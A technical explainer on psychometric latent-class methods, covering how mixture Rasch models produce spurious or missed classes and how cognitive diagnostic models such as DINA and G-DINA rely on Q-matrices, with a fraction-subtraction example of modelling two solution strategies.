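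The problem affects people with equal scores. Suppose a turner and a comparer each get two of the three items right. The turner's estimated ability, found by matching the expected total to the actual one, is 0.8. The comparer's is 1.4 on the first scale and 0.9 on the second, so the comparer's apparent advantage is mostly a product of the convention. Their expected scores don't depend on the convention, and are equal on these three items. But on a test of three items like item 3, with large angles and a single feature to match, the turner's expected score would be 1.4 and the comparer's 2.8. Rasch wanted comparisons between people not to depend on the choice of items, and in a mixture model this holds only within each class.

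## False classes and missed classes: how mixture models go wrong

A mixture Rasch model can fit better with two classes than with one even when everyone uses the same strategy. Psychometricians call the extra class spurious because it comes from a mistake in the model, not from a real group. The opposite error happens when a population contains two groups but a one-class model fits well enough that nobody looks for the second.

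### How one group becomes two

Suppose everyone who takes a five-item test uses the same strategy, and a two-parameter model describes them all. Every item has a difficulty of 0. Items 1 to 4 have a discrimination of 1, but item 5 has a discrimination of 2, so the chance of solving item 5 rises faster with ability. For simplicity, half the test-takers have an ability of −1 and half an ability of 1.

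| | Ability −1 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct) on each of items 1 to 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| P(correct) on item 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Difficulty a Rasch model needs for item 5 | 1 | −1 |

Half the population gets each item right, so a single Rasch model assigns all five the same difficulty. It predicts that 20 percent of people with only one right answer got item 5 right, but 9 percent did. It also predicts that 20 percent of people with four right answers missed item 5, and again the true figure is 9 percent. Low scorers find item 5 harder than the other items and high scorers find it easier, but the Rasch model requires the same gaps in difficulty for everyone.

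Mixture programs put people whose answers don't fit an existing class into a new one with its own item difficulties, as *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* explains. Here one class contains the weaker half of the examinees, with a difficulty of 1 for item 5, and the other contains the stronger half, with a difficulty of −1. Together the two classes reproduce the data exactly. With a more realistic spread of ability, the second class would improve the fit but not make it perfect. Item 5 is the hardest item in one class and the easiest in the other, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign of two strategies. The large gap in ability between the classes, which average 1.2 and 3.8 right answers, is one warning sign, although real strategies can also differ in how well they work.

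Lucky guesses distort difficulties in a similar way. Take two items with difficulties of −1.5 and 1.5, each with a 0.25 chance of a lucky guess. A Rasch model would have to place the items 2.9 units apart to match the chances of a person with ability 2, but only 1.1 apart for a person with ability −2, because guessing helps weak test-takers most on the hard item. Guessing seems to be a smaller problem than unequal discrimination. When researchers simulated guessing on items that all had a discrimination of 1, BIC almost never favored a second class.

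### A state mathematics test

Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, found what looked like false classes in a 2003 statewide eighth-grade mathematics test. According to *Xuelan's review*, a summary Qiu wrote for a university course, BIC selected three classes in most samples when the analysis included every item. It selected two after the researchers dropped the items that fitted a three-parameter model badly. A one-class model with unequal discrimination and guessing could describe the remaining items, so the second class may well have come from using the Rasch model.

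To test this explanation, Alexeev and colleagues simulated a single population that followed a two-parameter model. Kuang describes the design in another course summary, *xiaoxue's review*. Between 600 and 3,000 simulated people answered 10 or 30 items. About two thirds of the discriminations lay between 0.74 and 1.35 in the milder version and between 0.61 and 1.65 in the stronger one. The mixture Rasch model needed more than one class even in the milder version.

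*Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality* (Sen, 2014) describes a further simulation with 30 items, in which between one and ten items had discriminations of 1.25 to 2.75. The lower their discrimination, the more of these items it took to produce a second class. At the top of that range, a single item was enough.

Larger samples make false classes more likely, because the gain from fitting a wrong model more closely grows in proportion to the sample, while BIC's penalty grows much more slowly. Suppose a second class adds 12 parameters and, in a sample of 600, improves the first term of BIC by 20 points. The penalty is 77 points, so BIC favors one class. With 3,000 people and the same misfit, the improvement is about 100 points but the penalty is only 96, so BIC favors two.

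Unequal discrimination is a less likely explanation for the two groups in Rost's physics test. It tends to separate weak test-takers from strong ones, whereas Rost's theoretical and practical groups first appeared among people with middling scores.

### Ability, second skills and missing answers

Mixture models can also find false classes when they assume that ability is normally distributed within each class and it isn't. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed the general problem in 2003 with growth mixture models, which group people by how they change over time. According to Sen, they simulated a single population and found that one class fitted better when the data were normal, but two fitted better when they were not. This happens because a sum of normal curves can imitate many other shapes. For example, a distribution with a long right tail looks much like a large normal group with a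 small one further to the right.

Sen simulated tests of 10 or 28 items taken by single populations with various distributions of ability. The mixture Rasch model produced false classes when ability had two peaks or was spread evenly over a range. Mixtures of two- and three-parameter models were less prone to this error, perhaps partly because they need more parameters for each extra class.

A review by Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explains that if two classes have the same item difficulties and differ only in ability, the model makes exactly the same predictions as a single class whose ability distribution combines the two. Two classes may therefore fit better than one normal class simply because ability isn't normally distributed.

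Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014), in *Rasch Mixture Models for DIF Detection*, measured how often mixture models find false classes. They simulated 500 people answering 20 items that had the same difficulties for everyone. The people came from two groups, such as students at two types of school, whose average abilities were up to 4 units apart. With Rost and von Davier's two-parameter description of scores, the mixture Rasch model found more than one class in up to 53 percent of the data sets. That description can't produce a distribution with two separate peaks in the middle, so the model needed a second class to produce one.

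A test that draws on two skills can also produce false classes. In a mathematics test, long word problems will be relatively easy for good readers and relatively hard for everyone else. A mixture model has to divide people into classes, even though their mix of skills may vary continuously. *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes* reports simulations with two underlying abilities, in which the mixture Rasch model tended to find more than two classes, especially when the relation between abilities and items was complex.

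In simulations, Lee (2012) found that missing answers could also create false classes and bias the estimated parameters (*The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models*). Answers can be missing because people skip items, run out of time, or receive different versions of a test. Running out of time produced most of the classes that Geiser and colleagues found in the Mental Rotations Test.

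### Guessers who passed unnoticed

The opposite error, missing a real class, occurred in Mislevy and Verhelst's four-item simulation. A single Rasch model fitted acceptably although 200 of the 1,200 people guessed at random. The guessers' chance of success was between 15 and 30 percent and was highest on the item everyone else found hardest, which should have made them stand out. Adding a class of guessers made the fit nearly perfect (a chi-square of 0.008 on 3 degrees of freedom), but the improvement was not statistically significant.

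The single Rasch model had no separate class for guessers, so it underestimated how much the items differed in difficulty. The hardest and easiest items were 0.92 units apart, but the model estimated a gap of 0.58. Adding a class for guessers raised the estimate to 0.90. The two-class model also estimated the share of guessers at 16.4 percent, close to the true 16.7 percent.

The model couldn't reliably identify the guessers. Only people with no right answers were more likely than not to be guessers, with a probability of 0.53. Labelling all 143 of them this way would catch about 71 of the 200 guessers and mislabel 72 others. For someone with one right answer, the probability was 0.48 if that answer was on the hardest item and 0.13 if it was on the easiest.

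Random guessing is also a relatively easy case, because the analyst knows roughly what the answers should look like. Researchers use the same idea to find careless respondents to questionnaires. Most of their models assume that careless answers don't depend on what the items are like, according to *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*. When some test takers use a second strategy instead of guessing, the analyst usually doesn't know how difficult the items are under that strategy and has to estimate those difficulties from the same data.

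Even on a longer test, a mixture model could easily miss a real difference in strategy if only a few items reveal it. In another part of their simulation, Frick and colleagues made one of the 20 items harder and another easier by the same amount for half of the 500 people. Their models rarely detected the second class until the change reached about 3 units. A change that large cuts an average person's chance of answering one item correctly from 75 to 13 percent and raises it on the other from 25 to 87 percent. Turning and comparing differ by the same amount on item 1 of the three-item rotation test.

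### How many test-takers a mixture model needs

Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, simulated 158,400 data sets, each with 100 to 5,000 people, 10 to 50 items and two or three classes. They concluded that mixture item response models need more than 2,000 test-takers for stable results, even on short tests. That number rises with more classes or a more complex model. For items with several response categories, *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Mixed Polytomous Item Response Models* likewise found that estimates improved with more people and longer tests.

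Real studies may need even more people than this. Sen and Cohen started each analysis from the true item parameters, which are unknown in real data, and replaced data sets that led to absurd estimates, such as a difficulty of 1,904. Most published studies already fall short. A review of 101 applications found a median sample of 1,000 people and a minimum of 99. Rost's physics analysis used 711, after leaving out those who got every item right or every item wrong.

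Finding the right number of classes takes fewer people than estimating their item difficulties precisely. Sen and Cohen cite simulations by Li, Cohen, Kim and Cho (2009) in which 600 people seemed to be enough to find the right number of mixture Rasch classes using BIC. But those simulated data followed the fitted model. With real data, a larger sample makes the estimates more precise and small classes easier to find, but it also makes false classes more likely.

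### Richer models and score-free estimation

The most direct remedy for false classes is to let items differ in discrimination, and if necessary in guessing, within each class. In the five-item example, a two-parameter model needs only one class. To check that the richer model can still detect real classes, Alexeev and colleagues also simulated two classes with very different item difficulties. According to Kuang, BIC favored two classes in every data set with both the mixture Rasch and mixture two-parameter models.

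But richer models need larger samples, and they can be flexible enough to miss a real difference. The two-parameter model, for example, treated Ana and Ben's different methods as different levels of ability. A richer model can also still produce a false class if the true curves have a shape that its formula doesn't allow, such as an asymmetric one.

Frick and colleagues propose giving every class the same distribution of scores, to stop differences in ability from creating classes. In Rost's formula, each class has its own distribution, so a person's score affects which class the person seems to belong to. A shared distribution cancels out of the posterior probabilities, which then depend only on which items a person solved, given how many.

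In the three-item rotation test, a perfect score would then leave the probability that someone compares features at its starting value of 0.25, instead of lowering it to 0.13. For someone who missed only item 1, the probability would be 0.74, about the same as before.

When the simulated groups differed only in ability, this version found a false class in at most 0.2 percent of the data sets, compared with up to 53 percent for the older one. Its main drawback is that it ignores useful evidence when users of one strategy really score higher. It would probably avoid the false split in the five-item example too, since the two classes could no longer differ in their scores. But a false class could still appear with several highly discriminating items, because even among people with equal scores, those who solve one of these items are more likely to solve the others.

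### Outside variables

Information from outside the test can help show what a class represents. An analyst might check whether students taught a particular method tend to belong to one class, or include the teaching method in the model as a predictor of class membership. In *Different Approaches to Covariate Inclusion in the Mixture Rasch Model*, Li compares ways of including such predictors and uses American reading results from PISA 2009 to illustrate how much the choice matters.

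Wallin and Huang's review cites work by Allan Cohen and Daniel Bolt, who found that latent classes may correspond only weakly to the characteristics researchers normally compare, such as gender. A strong relation between the classes and another variable can also mislead. The false classes in the five-item example separate weak from strong test-takers, so they would be related to schooling, working memory and anything else correlated with ability. Better evidence would come from a variable that affects strategy but not overall ability, ideally one the researcher controls by randomly assigning people to different instructions.

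### Classes as differential item functioning

Some recent work treats latent classes as a form of differential item functioning (the DIF in Frick and colleagues' title). DIF occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of success on an item depending on their group. Researchers usually look for DIF between known groups, such as boys and girls. Cho and Suh (2025), in *Module 41 Differential Functioning IV Latent DIF*, call DIF latent when a mixture model has found the groups.

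To put two groups on one scale, researchers traditionally choose anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult for both. Wallin and Huang's review gives an example where that assumption fails. Three of five items are equally difficult for two groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. If the researcher mistakenly uses the last item as the anchor, the second group appears 0.8 units more able than it is. The first three items then seem harder for that group by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, and this mistaken account predicts exactly the same answers as the correct one.

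Penalized models replace the anchor with the assumption that most items don't differ between groups. The program minimizes the misfit plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the group differences, and this penalty shrinks small differences to zero. In the example, the differences add up to 1.4 under the correct account and 2.6 under the mistaken one, so the correct account has the smaller penalty.

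In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, Wallin and Huang (2026) apply a latent-class model to rating-scale answers when the researcher knows neither the groups nor the anchor items. Their model lets items differ in discrimination, so it avoids the main cause of false classes in the Rasch mixture model. But they warn researchers to interpret its results cautiously if many items differ between the classes.

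That is a serious limitation for research on strategies, because a different strategy can change the difficulty of nearly every item. In the rotation test with equal average abilities, switching from turning to comparing changes the difficulties of the three items by 3, 0.5 and −2. The penalty would favor the scale that makes item 2 equally hard for both groups, although the original scale fits the answers just as well.

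Wallin and Huang's review recommends comparing three models: an ordinary item response model, a mixture whose classes differ only in ability, and a mixture whose classes also differ on some items. Only an improvement in fit from the second model to the third is evidence that the items work differently in different classes. In the five-item example, however, if all three were Rasch models, the third would fit best even though everyone used the same strategy. The analyst therefore has to allow for unequal discrimination in all three.

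Even classes that pass this comparison may not be strategies. According to Wallin and Huang, they could reflect different response styles, different interpretations of the items, a wrongly specified distribution of ability, or a skill missing from the model. They write of the classes that "the fitted mixture does not establish which process produced them."

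## Cognitive diagnostic models and the table of required skills

An analyst using a mixture model has to interpret the classes after finding them, whereas a cognitive diagnostic model defines its classes in advance. The analyst lists the skills that a test draws on, and each possible combination of skills is a latent class. The model is also used to identify which skills a person has, not which procedure the person followed. De la Torre (2009) explains in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* that a single overall score can rank students but gives a teacher little help in deciding what to teach next.

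Psychometricians call these skills attributes, and a person's combination of them an attribute profile. Most models assume that a person either has an attribute or lacks it, so two attributes give four possible profiles, five give 32, and eight give 256.

### Four items, two skills

A hypothetical arithmetic test includes a bar chart of the trees in a park and has four items that draw on two skills. In the table, 1 means that an item requires the skill and 0 means that it doesn't.

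| Item | Reading a chart | Working out a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many oaks does the chart show? | 1 | 0 |
| 2. What is 20 percent of 60? | 0 | 1 |
| 3. If 20 percent of the oaks die, how many is that? | 1 | 1 |
| 4. If 35 percent of the birches are young, how many is that? | 1 | 1 |

The Q-matrix is a table of zeros and ones that shows which skills each item requires. The psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced it in 1983, and nearly every cognitive diagnostic model needs one. The models differ in how they calculate the probability of success from a person's skills and an item's requirements.

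The simplest widely used one is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate":

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η (eta) is 1 if the person has every skill the item requires and 0 otherwise. The slip probability, s, is the chance that someone with all the required skills gets the item wrong. The guessing probability, g, is the chance that someone who lacks at least one gets it right. Each item has its own s and g. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, people with every required skill succeed with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.2, however many skills they lack.

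Suppose those values hold for all four items and a quarter of the population has each profile. A person gets items 1 and 3 right and misses items 2 and 4. The table shows the posterior probability of each profile, calculated as in latent class analysis.

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 right | Item 4 wrong | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0256 | 0.17 |
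| Charts only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1152 | 0.76 |
| Percentages only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.02 |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.05 |

This person can probably read charts but not work out percentages, and probably got item 3 right by luck. Someone who gets only items 2 and 3 right has the same score, but the probabilities of the two single-skill profiles are swapped. The model can therefore separate people with equal scores, as long as they differ in the listed skills.

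Like latent class analysis, the model can't represent differences of degree. Even if some people are just better at percentages than others, it classifies each person as either having or lacking the skill. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (Wu, Martinková and Erosheva, 2026) studies a version in which mastery runs from 0 to 1. A person with a mastery of 0.7 applies the skill successfully on about 70 percent of the items, independently each time. *Higher-Order Latent Trait Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (de la Torre and Douglas, 2004) brings back a general ability θ. A higher θ makes each skill more likely, but θ has no effect on the answers once the skills are known. With this extension, the analyst also doesn't have to estimate the size of every class separately.

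The word "guessing" is misleading because, as de la Torre points out, g also covers people who solve an item systematically by a strategy that the Q-matrix leaves out. Somebody who has never learned to work out percentages might know that 20 percent is a fifth, and divide 60 by 5. If this shortcut were common enough to raise g on item 2 from 0.2 to 0.5, someone with the percentage skill would be 1.8 times as likely to answer correctly as someone without it, instead of 4.5 times. The model would treat the second strategy as noise. A high estimate of g is therefore worth investigating, although easy multiple-choice options could also cause it.

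### Relaxing the requirement of every skill

The DINO model replaces "and" with "or", so one of the listed skills is enough. De la Torre and Douglas note that such models make sense when people can solve a problem by several strategies. If item 2 listed both percentages and fractions, DINO would give people with either skill the same high chance of success. It would not show which skill a person with both had used.

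De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, covers both cases with the G-DINA model. For an item with two skills, the formula is

P(correct) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

where α₁ and α₂ are 1 if the person has the skill and 0 if not. The baseline β₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, β₁ and β₂ are the gains from each skill, and β₁₂ is the extra gain or loss from having both. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero gives DINA. Setting β₁₂ to zero gives an additive model, in which each skill helps by a fixed amount. The table shows possible probabilities for item 3.

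| Model | Neither | Charts only | Percentages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Additive | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| G-DINA | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The G-DINA row could contain almost any four numbers, but this flexibility requires estimating more probabilities. An item that requires four skills has 16 under G-DINA and two under DINA.

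Most of these models still assume that people who have every skill an item requires do better on it than people who lack any of them. Siegler's conflict-weight items violate this assumption if we treat considering distance as a skill, because children who ignore distance do better on them than Rule III users. A diagnostic model suits tests on which learning more never lowers performance, but people can do worse on some items after learning a more advanced strategy.

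### Where the entries come from

Experts usually fill in the Q-matrix by task analysis, working through each item and listing the skills it seems to need. They often disagree. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (Du, Shen and Ma, 2026) describes seven experts who coded a 20-item English reading test for eight skills. Their initial agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On one item, four experts listed causal inference, four listed understanding the literal meaning of a sentence, and two others each added a skill that nobody else had chosen. After discussion the kappa rose to 0.83, but the experts could have persuaded each other and still been wrong. Experts may also overlook steps that have become automatic for them, which *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang,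 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the expert blind spot.

A Q-matrix can also be based on test-takers' verbal reports. For the same reading test, 16 students wrote down how they had reached their answers, and two researchers turned the reports into a second Q-matrix. Such reports can reveal skills that experts missed. But if students report different methods for the same item, the researchers have to merge them into a single row of zeros and ones or leave some out, so the difference in strategy is lost before the model is fitted.

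Du and colleagues also had three language models draft Q-matrices from the test questions and skill definitions. One draft, after experts revised it, fitted the answers of 1,083 Chinese undergraduates better than the experts' own matrix, the students' matrix or any unrevised draft. Zhang and colleagues tested drafts for a thermodynamics test in a similar way, but they treat better fit as only one source of support for a matrix. That seems right, since a matrix can predict answers well without describing how students think.

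A third approach estimates the Q-matrix entries from test-takers' answers. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) reports simulations in which the program recovered between 75 and 100 percent of the Q-matrix, depending on the settings. Even a perfectly recovered Q-matrix doesn't name the skills its columns represent. The program can find that items 1, 3 and 4 share a requirement, but a person has to identify it as reading charts.

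Researchers often use test answers to check a matrix that experts wrote. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a study of physics tests, used the DINA model to flag doubtful entries, which three coders then reviewed. They changed 20 of 754 entries, or 2.7 percent. The study presents this as support for the original coding, but the coders accepted a change only if all three agreed, so the figure doesn't show how many entries the model flagged.

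*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), another physics study, had a less reassuring result. The researchers' matrix for 30 items agreed with another team's on all but three, but a validation algorithm proposed many changes. For several items, it proposed requiring all three skills in the study instead of just one. Under G-DINA, adding a skill to an item can never worsen the fit, because it only adds probabilities to adjust. The algorithm may have found skills that both teams missed, or it may have added skills to compensate for some other misfit.

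### What one wrong entry does

Suppose item 3 really needs both skills but the Q-matrix lists only chart reading. People who can read charts but not work out percentages now count as fully equipped, although they succeed only 20 percent of the time. They make up half of all chart readers, so the estimated slip probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.45. Adding a skill that an item doesn't need has the opposite effect. If the matrix says that item 1 also requires percentages, people who can only read charts count as unequipped but still get it right 90 percent of the time, and the guessing probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.43. (Both figures assume that the model otherwise still classifies people correctly.)

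The second mistake also makes it impossible to tell people who have only the chart-reading skill from people with neither skill based on their answers. No item would then require chart reading alone, so both groups would have the same predicted chance of answering each item correctly.

In *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, Rupp and Templin (2008) simulated a test of four skills and changed one Q-matrix entry for each item so that some skill combinations disappeared from the matrix. The model overestimated slip probabilities for items that had lost a skill and guessing probabilities for items that had gained one. It also misclassified many people whose profiles contained the removed combinations. Because the distorted probabilities point to the faulty items, an analyst who looks only at the final profiles would miss the best warning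 of errors in the matrix.

### Which Q-matrices can work at all

Even a correct Q-matrix may not allow anyone to recover the skills from the answers. A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameter values predict the same frequencies for every pattern of answers. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that the DINA model is identifiable exactly when its Q-matrix meets three conditions:

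- For every skill, at least one item requires that skill and nothing else.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in what remains of the matrix.

The invented test meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Without items 1 and 2, only items 3 and 4 remain, and each requires both skills. The table shows two sets of values that predict exactly the same answers. In both sets, all slip probabilities are 0.1 and the guessing probabilities for items 3 and 4 are 0.2.

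| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Share with neither skill | 25% | 23% |
| Share with charts only | 25% | 17% |
| Share with percentages only | 25% | 35% |
| Share with both skills | 25% | 25% |
| Guessing probability, item 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Guessing probability, item 2 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

In the first version, someone who gets only items 1 and 2 right is equally likely to have only the chart-reading skill or only the percentages skill (0.44 each). In the second, the probabilities are 0.04 for chart reading only and 0.92 for percentages only. The data can't distinguish the two versions, so the diagnosis depends on which one the program happens to find.

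Items 3 and 4 separate people with both skills from everyone else, so only the other two items can distinguish the remaining three classes. Counting parameters would not have revealed this problem, because the four items provide 15 independent frequencies and the model has only 11 unknowns. A fifth item that required only one of the skills would fix it.

Testing more people would not help. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers answering ten items with the same defect. Two sets of estimates fitted the data equally well, although the guessing probability for the second item was 0.20 in one set and 0.05 in the other.

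A second paper by Gu and Xu, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), showed that the same three conditions determine whether the answers can reveal the DINA model's Q-matrix along with its other parameters. It also studied a weaker standard, under which identification may fail for a few exceptional populations. A test with two single-skill items for each of two skills meets this weaker standard. It fails only when having one skill is statistically unrelated to having the other. When the skills are related, the items for one provide some information about the other. In a real sample, a weak relation between the skills would presumably leave the estimates very imprecise.

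More flexible models require at least as much from the test. According to Wu and colleagues, one well-known set of conditions for them requires two single-skill items per skill, plus at least one more item on which having that skill makes a difference. Writing single-skill items can be hard, since many real problems can't test one skill alone. De la Torre and Douglas think it is often unrealistic to expect a test to separate every profile, and suggest designing items so that the profiles it can't separate are at least similar.

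### Different skills, same answers

Two models can rest on different accounts of the skills and still predict the same answers. This problem is separate from identifiability, which concerns the parameter values within one kind of model. Psychometricians knew of it before diagnostic models became popular. Bechger, Verhelst and Verstralen (2000), in *Equivalent Linear Logistic Test Models*, showed that any weighted-sum model of item difficulty, the kind that Mislevy and Verhelst took from Fischer, has infinitely many equivalent versions. Maris and Bechger (2003), in *Equivalent MIRID Models*, studied related models that explain a complex item by its component steps, and found that different theories of the components can lead to equivalent models. Maris and Bechger took up the issue for diagnostic models in *Equivalent diagnostic classification models* (2009), a commentary on Rupp and Templin's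 review *Unique Characteristics of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2008).

Von Davier (2011), in *Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model*, proved that any DINA model can be rewritten without its "and" rule, as a compensatory model in which skills add up and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The rewritten model has different skills and a different Q-matrix but gives each pattern of answers the same probability as the original does. He extended the result in *The DINA model as a constrained general diagnostic model* (2014).

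One way to do this in the invented test is to add a third skill, "solving chart problems with percentages". Items 3 and 4 now require only this skill, while items 1 and 2 stay as they were. The predictions are the same as before, provided that the model allows only four profiles: none of the skills, charts only, percentages only, and all three. Since each item requires a single skill, it no longer matters whether skills combine by "and", by "or" or by addition. Quantargo's *Determination of a Statistically Equivalent DINA Model* documents a function in the statistical program R that produces such a version for any Q-matrix.

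A person fails DINO's "or" rule only by lacking every listed skill, so DINO becomes DINA if one swaps right answers with wrong ones and having a skill with lacking it. *A Proof of the Duality of the DINA Model and the DINO Model* concludes that it is essentially irrelevant which of the two a researcher fits, but this holds only after both swaps. With the original answers and the same Q-matrix, the two models make different predictions, and data can favor one over the other.

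A model with no component skills is the more troubling case for research on strategies, because the four classes in the invented test could just as well be groups of people who use different methods.

| Items the class can solve | Skill account | Strategy account |
|---|---|---|
| None | Has neither skill | Has no working method and guesses |
| Item 1 | Can only read charts | Uses a method that works only on item 1 |
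| Item 2 | Can only work out percentages | Uses a method that works only on item 2 |
| All four | Has both skills and combines them | Uses one general method for everything |

With the same class sizes and the same rates of slips and guesses, both accounts give every pattern of answers the same probability. In *On the Link Between Cognitive Diagnostic Models and Knowledge Space Theory*, Heller, Stefanutti and colleagues proved a similar but broader result, that a version of DINA with several strategies per item is equivalent to a model from knowledge space theory, a separate tradition that describes learners by the sets of problems they can solve.

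A skill profile is therefore good evidence of which items a person can reliably solve, if the Q-matrix is sound and the model is identifiable. It is much weaker evidence that the person has the named skills as separate abilities, or used them on a given item. Von Davier similarly thinks his proofs call into question any conclusion based on the estimates of one particular model.

Equivalent models can still give different predictions about the effects of a change. Suppose a teacher shows people in the percentages-only class how to read charts. On the skill account, they should then solve items 1, 3 and 4, since they now have all the skills those items require. On the strategy account, they have learned a method for item 1, which gives no particular reason to expect improvement on items 3 and 4.

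## Fraction subtraction: one data set, two ways to solve each problem

Psychometricians have tried many diagnostic models on one set of fraction problems. Kikumi Tatsuoka, who introduced the Q-matrix, published the data in a 1984 report on the errors students make with fractions. The public version contains 536 middle-school students' answers to 20 subtraction items, according to R Documentation's *Fraction Subtraction Data*. The items include 6/7 − 4/7 and 4 1/3 − 1 5/3, and R Documentation's *Fraction Subtraction and Addition Assessment Item Responses* lists them all.

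The data are probably popular because they are free to download and fraction subtraction breaks down into steps that are easy to name, but researchers disagree about the steps. R Documentation's *Fraction Subtraction Dataset with Different Subsets of Data and Different Q-Matrices* describes versions with 11, 12, 15 and 17 items, and with three to eight skills. The data also suit research on strategies because students can solve most of the problems in two ways.

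### Borrowing or converting

To solve 4 1/3 − 2 2/3, some students subtract the whole numbers and the fractions separately. They can't take 2/3 from 1/3, so they borrow one from the 4, rewrite 4 1/3 as 3 4/3, and subtract to get 1 2/3. Others convert both mixed numbers to improper fractions, work out 13/3 − 8/3 = 5/3, and convert the result back to 1 2/3.

Mislevy described these two strategies in a 1996 article, *Test Theory Reconceived*. De la Torre and Douglas (2008) built a diagnostic model on them in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*. Of the seven skills they list, each strategy uses five, including three that both use. The table shows which skills 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 would need, based on how they coded similar items.

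| Skill | Borrowing | Converting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fraction subtraction | This problem | This problem |
| Simplifying or reducing | Other problems only | This problem |
| Separating a whole number from a fraction | This problem | Never |
| Borrowing one from a whole number | This problem | Never |
| Converting a whole number to a fraction | Other problems only | Other problems only |
| Converting a mixed number to a fraction | Never | This problem |
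| Column borrowing (as in 13 − 8) | Never | This problem |

Some items require more skills with one strategy than with the other. A student who borrows can solve 3 7/8 − 2 with a single skill, separating the whole number from the fraction, but a student who converts needs four. For 2 − 1/3, borrowing takes four skills and converting takes three. Three of the 15 items that de la Torre and Douglas analysed, including 6/7 − 4/7, need the same skills either way, so they can't help tell the strategies apart.

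### A Q-matrix for each strategy

The multiple-strategy DINA model has one Q-matrix for borrowing and another for converting. Its formula is

η = max(η_borrow, η_convert)

Here η_borrow is 1 if the student has every skill needed to solve the item by borrowing, and 0 otherwise. η_convert is defined the same way for converting. η is the larger of the two, so it is 1 if the student has every skill for at least one strategy. As in the ordinary DINA model, the chance of success is 1 − s if η is 1 and g if η is 0.

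Suppose a student can subtract simple fractions, simplify, and convert whole numbers to fractions, but can't borrow or separate whole numbers from fractions. To solve the item 2 − 1/3 by borrowing, the student would have to rewrite 2 as 1 3/3, which takes skills the student lacks, so η_borrow is 0. The student can solve it by converting, which means working out 6/3 − 1/3 = 5/3 and simplifying, so η_convert and η are both 1. De la Torre and Douglas estimated a slip probability of 0.07 for this item, so the student's chance of success is 0.93. In their single-strategy model, which includes only borrowing, η would be 0 and the student's chance would be 0.17.

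The model applies this rule to each item separately, so a student may borrow on one and convert on the next. Mislevy had mostly assumed that a student sticks to one strategy, but he let the strategies differ in difficulty. In the multiple-strategy DINA model, an item's s and g are the same for both strategies. The model also assumes that students recognise which strategy they can carry out. Because it defines a strategy as a set of skills, it treats two procedures that use the same skills in a different order as one strategy.

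### Two strategies fitted no better than one

De la Torre and Douglas fitted this model to the answers of 2,144 students. The public file for the same 15 items has 536 students, exactly a quarter as many. They compared the model with the single-strategy DINA model and the NIDA ("noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate") model, both of which include only the borrowing strategy.

In NIDA, slips and guesses happen on each skill instead of on the item as a whole. Solving 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by borrowing takes four skills. Students who have these skills apply them correctly with estimated probabilities of 0.93, 0.99, 0.96 and 1.00, so a student with all four has a 0.88 chance of solving the problem. For a student who lacks only borrowing, the chance of getting that step right drops from 1.00 to 0.21, the probability of a lucky guess, and the chance of solving the problem drops to 0.19.

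| | NIDA | DINA, one strategy | DINA, two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 16 | 36 | 38 |
| BIC | 42,677 | 41,873 | 41,889 |
| AIC (Akaike's criterion) | 42,586 | 41,669 | 41,673 |
| Largest error in an item's share of right answers | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

NIDA fits badly because it gives each skill the same slip and guessing probabilities on every item. Both 3/4 − 3/8 and 6/7 − 4/7 count as needing only basic subtraction, so NIDA predicts equal success on them. In the DINA models, students who have that skill get the first right 72 percent and the second 96 percent of the time. The first item also requires finding a common denominator, which is not one of the seven skills.

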